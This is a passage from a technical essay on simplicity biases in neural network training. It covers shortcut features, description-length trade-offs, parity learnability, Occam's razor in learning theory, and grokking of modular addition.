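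P(f) also defines a code. A function with share P(f) gets a description of −log<sub>2</sub> P(f) bits, so a function that a random network computes once in 1,024 tries takes 10 bits. These lengths satisfy the condition that the sum of 2<sup>−L</sup> is at most 1, and the simplicity prior for this code is P(f) itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) applies the same conversion to a single trained network. It estimates the volume of the region of parameter space around the network where networks behave similarly, and interprets the negative logarithm of that volume as the network's information content. In the paper's language models, this quantity rose during training.

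### How Scimeca and colleagues compared the shares

Random sampling works for seven-bit functions but not for ResNet20, which would practically never classify drawings correctly by chance. Scimeca and colleagues used indirect methods instead. They first needed networks that relied on the features that ordinarily trained networks hardly ever use. To get a network that used orientation, for example, they trained it on drawings that combined the features freely, with orientation as the label.

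They then moved each network's weights by varying distances in a random direction and trained it again on the set where all features agree. The distance at which a network stops returning to its original feature indicates the size of that feature's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to that feature. Networks that used color returned to it even after their weights were moved far away. Networks that used other features switched to color more often as the distance grew.

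| Feature | Parameters needed | Rank in use by ResNet20 | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

A second method draws a curve through parameter space from a network that uses color to one that uses orientation, such that every network on the curve fits the training data. Networks on this curve used color until close to the orientation end. Moving the parameters in random directions also raised the loss more slowly for color networks than for orientation networks.

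This evidence suggests that color has the largest share, but none of it measures volume directly. The basin test is also partly circular, because it measures where training leads, which the share is supposed to explain. Distances are also a poor guide to volume. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, a minimum that is twice as flat along each of N parameters occupies 2<sup>N</sup> times the volume, so a modest difference in width could mean an enormous difference in share.

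Researchers still dispute whether volume in parameter space explains the outcome of training at all. In some experiments, researchers drew random weights until a network fit its training data perfectly, and the resulting networks generalized poorly. Other experiments, which estimated volumes with methods from physics, supported the theory. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two sets of experiments had used datasets of different sizes. They estimated volumes for sizes in between, using networks with binary weights, and found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the dataset grows. If this holds for ordinary networks, volume predicts the outcome of training better when there is plenty of data than when there is little.

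### One pair of rules under several measures

In the table above, scale is simpler than shape by the number of parameters needed, but shape is simpler by the size of its basin. Noise in either measurement might explain this. Mingard and colleagues provide a cleaner example with inputs of five bits, where a rule is a list of 32 answers, one for each input. The first rule is true if the fourth bit is 1, so with the inputs in counting order, its answers are `0011` repeated eight times. The second rule is true if the last two bits are equal, which gives `1001` repeated eight times.

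| Measure | Fourth bit is 1 | Last two bits are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Length in Python | 9 characters | 10 characters |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the answers | 20 | 20 |
| Thresholds needed | 1 | 2 |
| Degree as a polynomial, with bits written as −1 and +1 | 1 | 2 |

The two rules are equally simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, because each list of answers contains four new patterns before it only repeats itself. Their Python code differs by a single character. But when Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random networks, none computed the second rule, so they put the share of random networks that compute it below 10<sup>−8</sup>. A code based on P(f) therefore needs at least 26.6 bits for the second rule, not much less than the 32 bits needed to write out all its answers. The same kind of network, trained on 16 of the 32 inputs, learned the first rule but did not generalize well on the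 second.

So the second rule is among the simplest in one code and almost incompressible in another, which means its simplicity depends on the code. This does not contradict the formula for P(f), which sets only an upper limit. Complex functions must have a small share, but simple ones may too. Mingard and colleagues also found that the network's disadvantage can disappear with more data. When trained on 100 of the 128 answers for seven-bit inputs, the network generalized well on the corresponding rule.

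Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists most of the measures discussed here and expects them to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions, because each reflects how much information is needed to describe a function. The two five-bit rules are certainly constructed. For images, the strongest support for this view comes from a measure that requires no training.

### What researchers can read from an untrained network

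In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fed images to networks with random weights and tried to predict each image's color, shape and texture from the activity of the upper layers. They used a linear decoder, which can only compute weighted sums of the activities, so high accuracy means that the feature is already in an easily usable form in the random network. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The decoder predicted color perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

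They then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. Color was much easier to decode from the trained network than shape when those two were paired, and shape was much easier to decode than texture when those two were paired. In some layers, the less decodable feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, although it predicted every label.

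Decoding from an untrained network therefore predicted which feature would win in both pairs. The test takes little compute, and its result matches Scimeca and colleagues' finding that color comes before shape. Simplicity measured this way depends on the architecture, because a different kind of network with random weights might represent the same features differently.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Each input had 32 bits. The first half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried a hard feature based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. A network with several layers, trained on 256 examples, relied on the hard feature when the easy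 one had almost no predictive value. But when the easy feature matched the label in 80 percent of examples, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. Relying on the easy feature in this way lowers accuracy even on the training distribution, as it did for the networks of Shah and colleagues that ignored perfectly predictive slabs.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms "predictivity" and "availability" for two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature points to the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. The two are hard to separate in most datasets, so the paper used generated data in which each could be set independently.

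Each example has a core feature and a potential shortcut feature. Both are random numbers that average +μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is at zero, and a larger μ makes the feature more predictive, so a μ of 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85 and a μ of 1.28 gives 0.90. The network's input is a list of 100 numbers. To produce it, the researchers multiply each feature by an amplification factor, spread it over the 100 numbers in a random direction, and add the two results. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing how often it is right. They can also lower a feature's availability by passing it through layers of a random network, which they call nesting.

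A network can reasonably rely to some extent on the weaker feature, since it carries information too. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut feature minus the optimal classifier's.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied too much on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. For example, when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, networks relied more on the shortcut even though its predictivity was 0.85 and the core feature's was 0.90. In this setting, deeper networks were more biased. Networks with a nonlinear activation function (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than linear ones, which stayed close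 to the optimum. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks simply learn the rule with the shortest description. Both features need one threshold, and multiplying a number by 64 hardly changes the length of the rule. Amplification does affect gradient descent, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the size of its input. It also matters in parameter space, because a network needs larger weights to produce the same score from a feature with smaller values. Neither effect can fully explain the results, because both also occur in linear networks.

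Hermann and colleagues analyze mathematically how strongly the function learned by a very wide network with one hidden layer responds to rescaling each of two features. A linear network always responds equally to both. A ReLU network responds more strongly to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network therefore responds more strongly to the more amplified one. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.90, it responds more strongly to the less predictive feature when that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's.

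This result shows the direction of the bias but not its size, and the theory is probably a poor guide to size because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the response, and the derivation uses an approximation of the ReLU network's formula. The result is better evidence that nonlinear networks can have such a bias than that the bias is always large enough to matter.

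Experiments with images suggest that networks often favor features that take up more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors served as the two features, and trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the pictures. The network relied more on the larger object's color, even when that color was less predictive. They also trained the same classifier on the Waterbirds photographs. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on photographs with the wrong background for the bird fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's color all improved accuracy on these photographs. Networks may therefore use the background as a shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture.

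Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside generated data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label increased. High measured availability may therefore partly reflect high predictivity.

### The number of examples a feature needs

Another way to rank features is by how much data a network needs to learn them. Paren uses parity, which is true if an odd number of certain bits are 1. In these experiments, only half of the input bits count toward the parity, and the network has to learn which ones. A multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network, reliably learned the rule for 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about one eighth of all possible inputs. For 22 bits, it needed ten times as many examples.

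Parity also shows that this ranking can differ greatly from one based on description length. A program for parity is a few symbols long, whatever the number of bits. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) set a network's weights by hand so that it computed parity exactly, then added random noise to the weights and trained the network. Training restored the rule when the noise was small, but when there was enough noise to make the starting point resemble an ordinary random network, gradient descent could not find the rule, even though the network could represent it.

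How hard a rule is to learn also depends on the inputs. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a small change in the input distribution dramatically changed how well a network learned the parity of 5 bits out of 128. When every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no single bit is correlated with the parity, so gradient descent starts without a signal, as it does with slab features. If the bits are slightly biased, each relevant bit is weakly correlated with the parity.

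The type of network matters too. Paren trained a transformer for 10,000 steps and found that more data helped at first and then hurt. The transformer learned the 16-bit rule from 8,000 examples, but when every example was new it failed beyond 10 bits, because it could not fit such varied data in 10,000 steps. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it learned rules of up to 20 bits from 240,000 examples. The transformers did better than the perceptrons with wrong labels but worse on long parities. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

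A related measure is sensitivity, or how readily a function's answer changes when one input bit changes. Parity is the extreme case, since changing any relevant bit reverses the answer. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers have a stronger bias toward low-sensitivity functions than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. A parity rule is therefore presumably more "complex" for a transformer than for an LSTM, although its shortest program is the same for both.

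### Frequencies and polynomials

For images and other continuous inputs, researchers can measure how much a network's output bends and oscillates, for example by breaking the network's function into waves of different frequencies. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) summarizes work by Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, who found that networks learn the low-frequency waves first. It also describes a study by Teney's group, which found that networks with random weights are biased toward functions of a particular complexity. The study measured complexity by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, and traced the bias to components such as the activation function.

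Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 work on joined digits and photographs appeared earlier, use polynomials. They take two inputs from the dataset, blend one gradually into the other, and record the network's output along the way. They then express this curve as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, in which T<sub>k</sub> has degree k and crosses zero k times. If c<sub>k</sub> is the amount of T<sub>k</sub> in the sum, the effective degree is

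ED = Σ k·|c<sub>k</sub>|

averaged over many pairs of inputs. An output that changes in a straight line from −1 to 1 is T<sub>1</sub> and has an effective degree of 1. One that falls from 1 to −1 and rises back to 1 along a parabola is T<sub>2</sub> and has an effective degree of 2. The first is the pattern of a linear feature and the second that of a 3-slab feature, so for these curves the measure ranks features as counting thresholds does. Unlike that count, it can also be computed for large networks.

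Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 27 combinations of training settings. The effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, higher than that of measures based on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. The total size of the weights, a traditional measure of complexity, correlated negatively with the gap. For each measure, they reported whichever variant correlated best. They also tested versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, that other researchers had adapted to classify photographs. Effective degree again rose with the gap, while the sharpness measures fell as the gap grew in at least one group of models.

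This is good evidence that smoother functions generalize better to new inputs from the same source. But the effective degree is a single number for a whole network, so it does not rank the features in the data.

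## Whether a shortcut is the correct choice for a learner that prefers simplicity

When a learner relies on color and labels a polar bear a swan, its preference for simplicity may have worked as it should. A shortcut is often slightly less accurate than the general rule even on the training distribution, so judging whether it was the correct choice requires comparing the simplicity gained with the accuracy lost, which is possible when both are measured in bits.

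### The cost of a rule and the cost of its mistakes

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit the labels by describing a rule and then correcting the rule's mistakes, which is called a two-part code. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Marty and colleagues use this principle to model how neural networks choose features.

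A rule in this setting gives each possible label a probability, and a label to which it gave probability p costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A label that the rule predicts with certainty costs nothing, and a label that it can only guess at, with probability 1/2, costs one bit. For N examples, the part of the message that depends on the choice of rule has an average length of

L + N·d

where L is the length of the rule and d is its excess cost, the average number of bits that a label costs beyond what the best possible predictor would pay. The sender pays L once and d for every label, so short rules win when there are few examples and accurate rules win when there are many.

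If the shortcut has length L<sub>s</sub> and excess cost d<sub>s</sub>, and the general rule has L<sub>g</sub> and d<sub>g</sub>, the two messages are equally long when L<sub>s</sub> + N·d<sub>s</sub> = L<sub>g</sub> + N·d<sub>g</sub>. Solving for N gives the crossover:

N = (L<sub>g</sub> − L<sub>s</sub>) / (d<sub>s</sub> − d<sub>g</sub>)

For example, if the general rule is 350 bits longer and saves 0.1 bit per label, the two rules give messages of equal length at 3,500 examples. The shortcut's message is 250 bits shorter with 1,000 examples and 650 bits longer with 10,000.

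Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the rule with the shortest two-part message is also the most probable rule for a Bayesian whose prior matches the code. So below the crossover, someone who starts from a simplicity prior and reasons correctly will consider the shortcut more probable than the general rule. Marty and colleagues similarly call memorizing rational when there are too few examples for any structured rule to shorten the total message.

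When the shortcut fits the training distribution perfectly, as EQUAL-COUNT does, neither rule needs extra bits to encode the labels. The crossover is then infinite, so more data of the same kind never helps. A few counterexamples change this. If 1 percent of the strings were like `)(()`, EQUAL-COUNT would mislabel them and, even with its confidence set to 99 percent, would need 0.08 extra bits per label. NESTED is 112 bits longer in Python, so the crossover would be at about 1,400 strings, only 14 of them counterexamples.

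### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch between features where the formula predicts. They used images of handwritten digits, labeled by whether the digit is 5 or higher. The digit's shape is the intended feature, and the images have two others. Each digit is red or green, and the researchers split the images into two groups in which the colors have opposite meanings. The rightmost column of each image can also contain a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a bank of random patterns for the image's group. A network that has memorized the patterns can identify an image's group and then infer the label from the color.

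In one setup, the watermarks are missing and three quarters of the images belong to the same group. Color alone therefore predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time, and encoding each label given the color takes an average of 0.81 bits. The shape of the digit determines the label completely, so the digit rule doesn't need these extra bits. For every 1,000 bits by which the digit rule is longer than the color rule, the learner should switch from color to shape about 1,230 examples later.

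To apply the formula, the researchers needed the length of each rule, but nobody can write down a short program for recognizing handwriting. They estimated the lengths with prequential coding, which Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had applied to deep networks in 2018. In this method, a sender transmits the labels in order. Before each label arrives, the receiver trains a network on the labels received so far, then uses the network's prediction to decode the new one. The early labels take more bits because the network has learned little, and the later ones take fewer. By the end, the receiver has a trained network that contains the rule, even though the sender never transmitted it.

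The length of the rule is then the total excess loss during learning, meaning the bits needed to encode the labels beyond those needed with the final network. For example, if the loss falls steadily from one bit to zero over the first 1,000 examples, the rule has a length of 500 bits. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. Training a new network after every label would take too long, so the researchers trained one only at exponentially increasing dataset sizes. They measured each feature separately by shuffling all the others among the images.

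They then trained small fully connected networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present, and found the feature each network relied on most by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images. In the first setup, the networks relied on color when they had few examples and on the digits when they had many. Across all variations of the experiment, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. For example, making color noisier made the networks switch at a smaller dataset size, as the theory predicts, because the noise raises d<sub>s</sub>. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump because each candidate rule uses only one kind of feature.

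A second setup produced a switch in the opposite direction. The two groups were equally large, so color alone did not predict the label, and the researchers reversed 15 percent of the labels at random before coloring the digits. The digit rule was then right 85 percent of the time, and encoding each label with it took 0.61 bits. The color and the watermark together gave the label exactly, but using them meant recognizing 100 patterns, which would take 3,200 bits to write out. As the dataset grew, the networks relied more and more on the digits and then switched to the watermarks, even though the digit rule was more robust and would also have worked on images with new watermarks. When there were more patterns to recognize, the networks needed more data before they switched.

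The watermark rule fails off-distribution as a shortcut does, but it is not a shortcut in the narrow sense because it is more complicated than the digit rule. While data was limited, the preference for simplicity led the network to learn the general rule. Marty and colleagues conclude that, in some cases, a network learns the robust rule only when the dataset is neither too small nor too large.

The experiment is good evidence that networks trade simplicity against accuracy roughly as the two-part code requires, at least when the networks are small and the features are cleanly separated. But it measures length with the same kind of network whose behavior it predicts. It therefore shows that we can predict which of two features a network will use from how fast networks learn each one alone, but not that networks find the rule with the shortest program.

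### A shortcut that costs more than it saves

The noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues is a harder case for this view, because the networks relied on a 95 percent predictive linear feature and ignored 49 perfectly predictive slab features. Their appendix gives enough detail to roughly count the bits on each side.

In about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, the linear feature carries no information about the label. The receiver can recognize these examples by the feature's small values, so the sender needs only one bit for each of their labels. That is about 4,000 bits in total, or an average of 0.1 bit per training label. Listing the 2,000 examples that a simple threshold gets wrong would instead take about 11,450 bits. The networks stored much of this label information in their weights. The least accurate network reached a training accuracy of 98.4 percent, which requires storing at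 least about 1,500 bits about these labels. An accuracy of 99.9 percent requires at least about 3,700.

The slab rule is much shorter. The researchers had rotated the data, so each slab feature is a weighted sum of all 50 inputs. Writing down the rule therefore takes 50 weights and the six thresholds between the seven slabs. The features run from −1 to 1 and the gaps between slabs are 0.2 wide, so every number can be rounded to six bits. That makes 336 bits, or about 350 including a few to specify which label comes first.

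These numbers are the same as in the earlier example, so the crossover is at 3,500 examples, and the networks had more than eleven times as many. This estimate favors the linear rule by counting its description as zero bits. Describing the linear rule also requires specifying 50 weights, so the slab rule is only a few dozen bits longer and the true crossover is at a few hundred examples. An ideal learner using this code would have chosen a slab feature.

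The loss function explains part of the difference. It penalizes a network's mistakes but not its description length, which is the first part of the two-part code. Storing an exception takes about as many bits as it saves, so memorizing it wouldn't help a learner that minimized both parts, but it does lower the network's loss.

Penalizing large weights, known as weight decay, did not help. Shah and colleagues excluded strong weight decay from their search because networks trained with it no longer memorized the exceptions and stayed at 95 percent accuracy on both the training and the test data, even after 10 million updates.

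### The same comparison in codes closer to the network

A network with one hidden layer needs more numbers to store the slab rule than the 50 weights and six thresholds that define it. It has to build the rule from about six hidden units, each with its own copy of the 50 weights and its own threshold. With the output layer, that makes 313 numbers. The rounding errors of the copies add up, so each number needs about eight bits, for a total of about 2,500 bits. This raises the crossover to 25,000 examples, which is still fewer than the networks had.

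The result is different if a rule's length is the number of bits needed to encode the labels while the network learns the rule, the measure Marty and colleagues used. Shah and colleagues mention that 6,000 examples were enough for a network to learn 7-slab features in data with 20 inputs. If the network could only guess until it had seen all of them, at one bit per label, the slab rule would be 6,000 bits long. The noisy dataset has 50 inputs and narrower gaps between the slabs, so learning the rule there probably takes more bits, though no more than the 40,000 needed to guess every label in the training set.

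| Code | Length of the slab rule | Crossover | Cheaper feature at 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 350 bits | 3,500 examples | slab |
| Weights of a small network | 2,500 bits | 25,000 examples | slab |
| Learning cost | 6,000 to 40,000 bits | 60,000 to 400,000 examples | linear |

The linear feature therefore probably becomes the correct choice. This is uncertain because 6,000 examples were enough in the smaller dataset, but fewer might have sufficed. If learning the slab feature took fewer than 4,000 bits, it would be the correct choice in this code too.

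Calling the choice correct also means less under this code, which gives short descriptions to whatever the network learns quickly. The claim is then close to saying that the network learns what it learns quickly. It can still be tested, because it predicts that the same networks will switch to the slabs when given several hundred thousand examples. If they kept using the linear feature, their choice would be incorrect even under this code.

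A solution's share of parameter space also determines a description length for it, with smaller shares giving longer descriptions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) builds a two-part code from such lengths. The bit count above limits how large a share a memorizing network can have. To a network that ignores the slabs, the labels of the 4,000 uninformative examples look like coin flips, and no code can describe a typical series of 4,000 coin flips in much less than 4,000 bits. A network that has memorized them all must therefore have a tiny share, and a preference for simplicity favors it over the slab rule only if the slab rule's share is even smaller.

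### Three separate claims

The statement that a learner was right to choose a shortcut can stand for different claims, which need different evidence:

- **The ideal prior prefers the shortcut.** A learner that compared all rules in a fixed language, such as Python, would choose it given the same data.
- **The network's own prior prefers the shortcut.** The shortcut takes up more of the parameter space, or costs the network less to learn, by enough to make up for its mistakes.
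- **Greedy training misses the shortest rule.** Gradient descent changes the current network in small steps, each of which lowers the loss, and can end at a rule that is not the best one under either prior.

For EQUAL-COUNT, the ideal prior favors the shortcut if rules are written in Python and the general rule if they are written in a formal grammar. For the noisy linear feature, the ideal prior clearly favors the slabs. The network's prior may favor the linear feature, depending on how one measures that prior, but training does not find the shortest written rule regardless.

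The two claims call for different remedies. If the ideal prior gives the shortcut a higher probability, a better optimizer will find the shortcut more reliably, and only different data or a different language for expressing rules can help. If greedy training is at fault, a better search or objective could lead the network to the general rule with the existing data. Experiments so far cannot fully separate these cases, because when a network never reaches a rule, its failure doesn't show whether the objective would have favored that rule.

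### Starting from a perfect network

One way around this problem is to start training at the perfect solution and see whether the network stays there. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* for six formal languages, including properly nested parentheses, strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and a tiny fragment of English. For each language, they started with a small recurrent network, built by hand or found in an earlier search, that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities.

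They then tried to improve these networks under different objectives. The description-length objective adds the number of bits needed to encode the network to the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. The usual alternatives replace the network's length with a penalty on the size of its weights, either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). They searched with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best, because the length in bits changes in jumps and has no gradient. The results for nested parentheses were as follows.

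| Objective | Length of the network | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect starting network | 113 bits | 0.0% |
| Description length | 113 bits | 0.1% |
| L1 | 753 bits | 7.5% |
| L2 | 1,140 bits | 10.7% |
| No penalty, with a limit on length | 353 bits | 15.1% |

The description-length objective kept the perfect network, while the others moved the search from it to networks with longer descriptions, which fit the training strings better and new strings worse. Penalizing the size of the weights does little to prevent this, because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits. Abudy and colleagues write weights as fractions, so 0.1 becomes 1/10, while 0.02234, though smaller, becomes the much longer 1117/50,000.

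The earlier example also used nested parentheses, and there a shortcut could remain the better choice however much data there was. It can't here, because these networks are trained only on correct strings and have to predict each symbol. A network that only balanced the counts would give some probability to strings like `)(`, which never occur, and so would have a higher loss on every string that does occur. The crossover to the general rule therefore comes after a finite amount of data.

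The description-length objective did not always keep the perfect solution either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2 percent above the optimum. The new network was 252 bits shorter and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the 500 training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would give a shorter total description only with more than about 14,000 training strings, so the imperfect network was the correct choice under this objective. When the search could change the weights but not the structure, it shortened the network to 490 bits and the test loss stayed at the optimum.

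Gradient descent also moved away from perfect networks in the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it. For nested parentheses, the length rose from 148 bits to about 4,900 or more under every objective. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence. Without a penalty, the test loss rose only from 0.8 to 1.0 percent above the optimum. It rose to 5.0 percent with L1 and 4.4 percent with L2, but these penalties had a coefficient of 1, while the weight decay in Shah and colleagues' search was at most 0.0005. A penalty that strong would probably damage most networks. Abudy and colleagues could not run their own objective with gradient descent, so the direct comparison covers only the genetic algorithm and small networks.

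Shaw and colleagues constructed a description-length objective for transformers that does have a gradient. It treats the weights as random and measures their description length under a flexible prior that adapts during training. They also hand-built a transformer that solves an algorithmic task with a short description. This solution generalized well and scored better on the objective, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it. This is the clearest case of greedy training missing a short rule, because the objective favored the general solution. Together the two studies suggest that ordinary objectives do little to keep a network at the shortest rule, and that a better objective is not enough to get it there.

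### Whether the simplicity of one rule guarantees anything

All these comparisons assume that a shorter rule deserves more trust. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question this in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. They accept that statistical learning theory justifies a preference for simplicity, but only in the class of models, which is the set of all rules a learner could return. The theory measures a class by its capacity, roughly how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there is enough data, every rule in the class has nearly the same error on the training examples as on new examples from the same source, regardless of how the learner chooses among them.

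This guarantee does not depend on how simple the individual rules are. A class of ten extremely complicated rules, fixed before seeing any data, has very low capacity. The curves sin(αx) have infinite capacity, even though α is their only adjustable number.

Large neural networks do not form a simple class. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels, so low training error alone does not guarantee that they will generalize. Many researchers therefore consider the simplicity of the particular network that training produces, measured by the size of its weights, its smoothness or its Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these properties depend on the language of description, and they know of no theorem that links any of them to generalization as capacity is linked to it. They argue that calling these properties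 "simplicity" presents a substantive assumption as a familiar principle.

The error bound for the shortest consistent rule depends on the length of a single rule, but it isn't the missing theorem, because it holds for any code fixed before seeing the data. A code that describes NESTED in one bit is allowed, and with 10,000 training strings it lowers the guaranteed error for NESTED from 2.2 to 0.04 percent without making the rule any simpler. The bound works because only a few rules can have short descriptions, which is a fact about the set of short rules and not about any one of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about modern bounds of this type, which are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior.

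*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. It studies the regret of prequential coding, which is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels as they arrive minus the number needed under the final network. Labels that the network has memorized add to the regret because they took many bits to encode when they arrived but take almost none under the final network. Under certain conditions, the average regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short descriptions to the weights that training tends to produce. Among 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error.

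The correlation is not very surprising, because each batch of labels is new to the network when the network predicts it, which makes the regret close to a running measurement of the gap. The theorem meant to turn the regret into a guarantee adds a term to its bound for describing which examples were in the training set. If the network makes no training errors, that term alone is large enough for the bound to allow every test answer to be wrong. The theorem's conditions can also fail for networks that memorize heavily, as those in the noisy slab experiment did.

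Without a general theorem, the case for preferring simple rules depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, whether people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, and whether particular domains, such as photographs, have a structure that suits neural networks. They find the first assumption too strong to explain much, and think the last gives up on a general principle in favor of studying domains one by one. On this view, the bit counts can show that a learner correctly followed its preference for simplicity, but whether that preference is suitable depends on the task.

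## When training finds a compact algorithm and when heuristics accumulate

A preference for simplicity helps only on tasks that have simple solutions. Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* includes this condition in its hypothesis that training in effect searches for simple programs. In a reply to a reader, Furman says that success requires both a learner biased toward simple procedures and real tasks that tend to have simple solutions.

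Furman applies the hypothesis that training searches for a short program to the 2017 experiment with random labels. If the hypothesis is right, a classifier should generalize to new photographs only when it is trained on the real labels, because random labels can only be stored as a list. The hypothesis would also explain why larger networks usually do better despite having more room to memorize, since a larger search space gives training more chances to find the short program.

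Furman uses "program" to mean the procedure that the weights carry out, which is built from simple, reusable parts. A network that stores the answer to every possible question computes the same function as one that works the answers out, but the two contain different programs.

The hypothesis also holds only if gradient descent can reach the short program, and Furman grants that it sometimes can't. Pseudorandom functions have short programs, yet their outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key. If gradient descent could learn them in a reasonable time, it could break the encryption that relies on them.

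### Adding numbers on a circle

The clearest case of a network finding a compact algorithm is Furman's example of modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

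Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network computes its answers:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the point at angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A sum that goes all the way around the circle returns to the start, which takes care of the remainder.
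3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would then score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

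Several findings support this reading of the weights. Ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost the whole matrix that turns the hidden units' activity into answers. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. The most convincing evidence came from deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, though it would have raised the loss if the network still depended on memorized answers.

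Other kinds of model can learn this algorithm too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### When the algorithm becomes cheaper than a table

The 26,000-bit table of training answers stores some 3,830 of them at log<sub>2</sub> 113, or about 6.8 bits, each, and every further pair adds another 6.8. The trigonometric algorithm has a fixed length. In Python it takes 80 characters, or 640 bits, apart from the line that loads the cosine function:

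`max(range(113),key=lambda c:sum(cos(k*(a+b-c)*tau/113)for k in(14,35,41,42,52)))`

Written in Python, the algorithm is as long as a table of 94 answers, so a learner biased toward shorter Python programs would end up with the algorithm rather than the table once there were about a hundred pairs.

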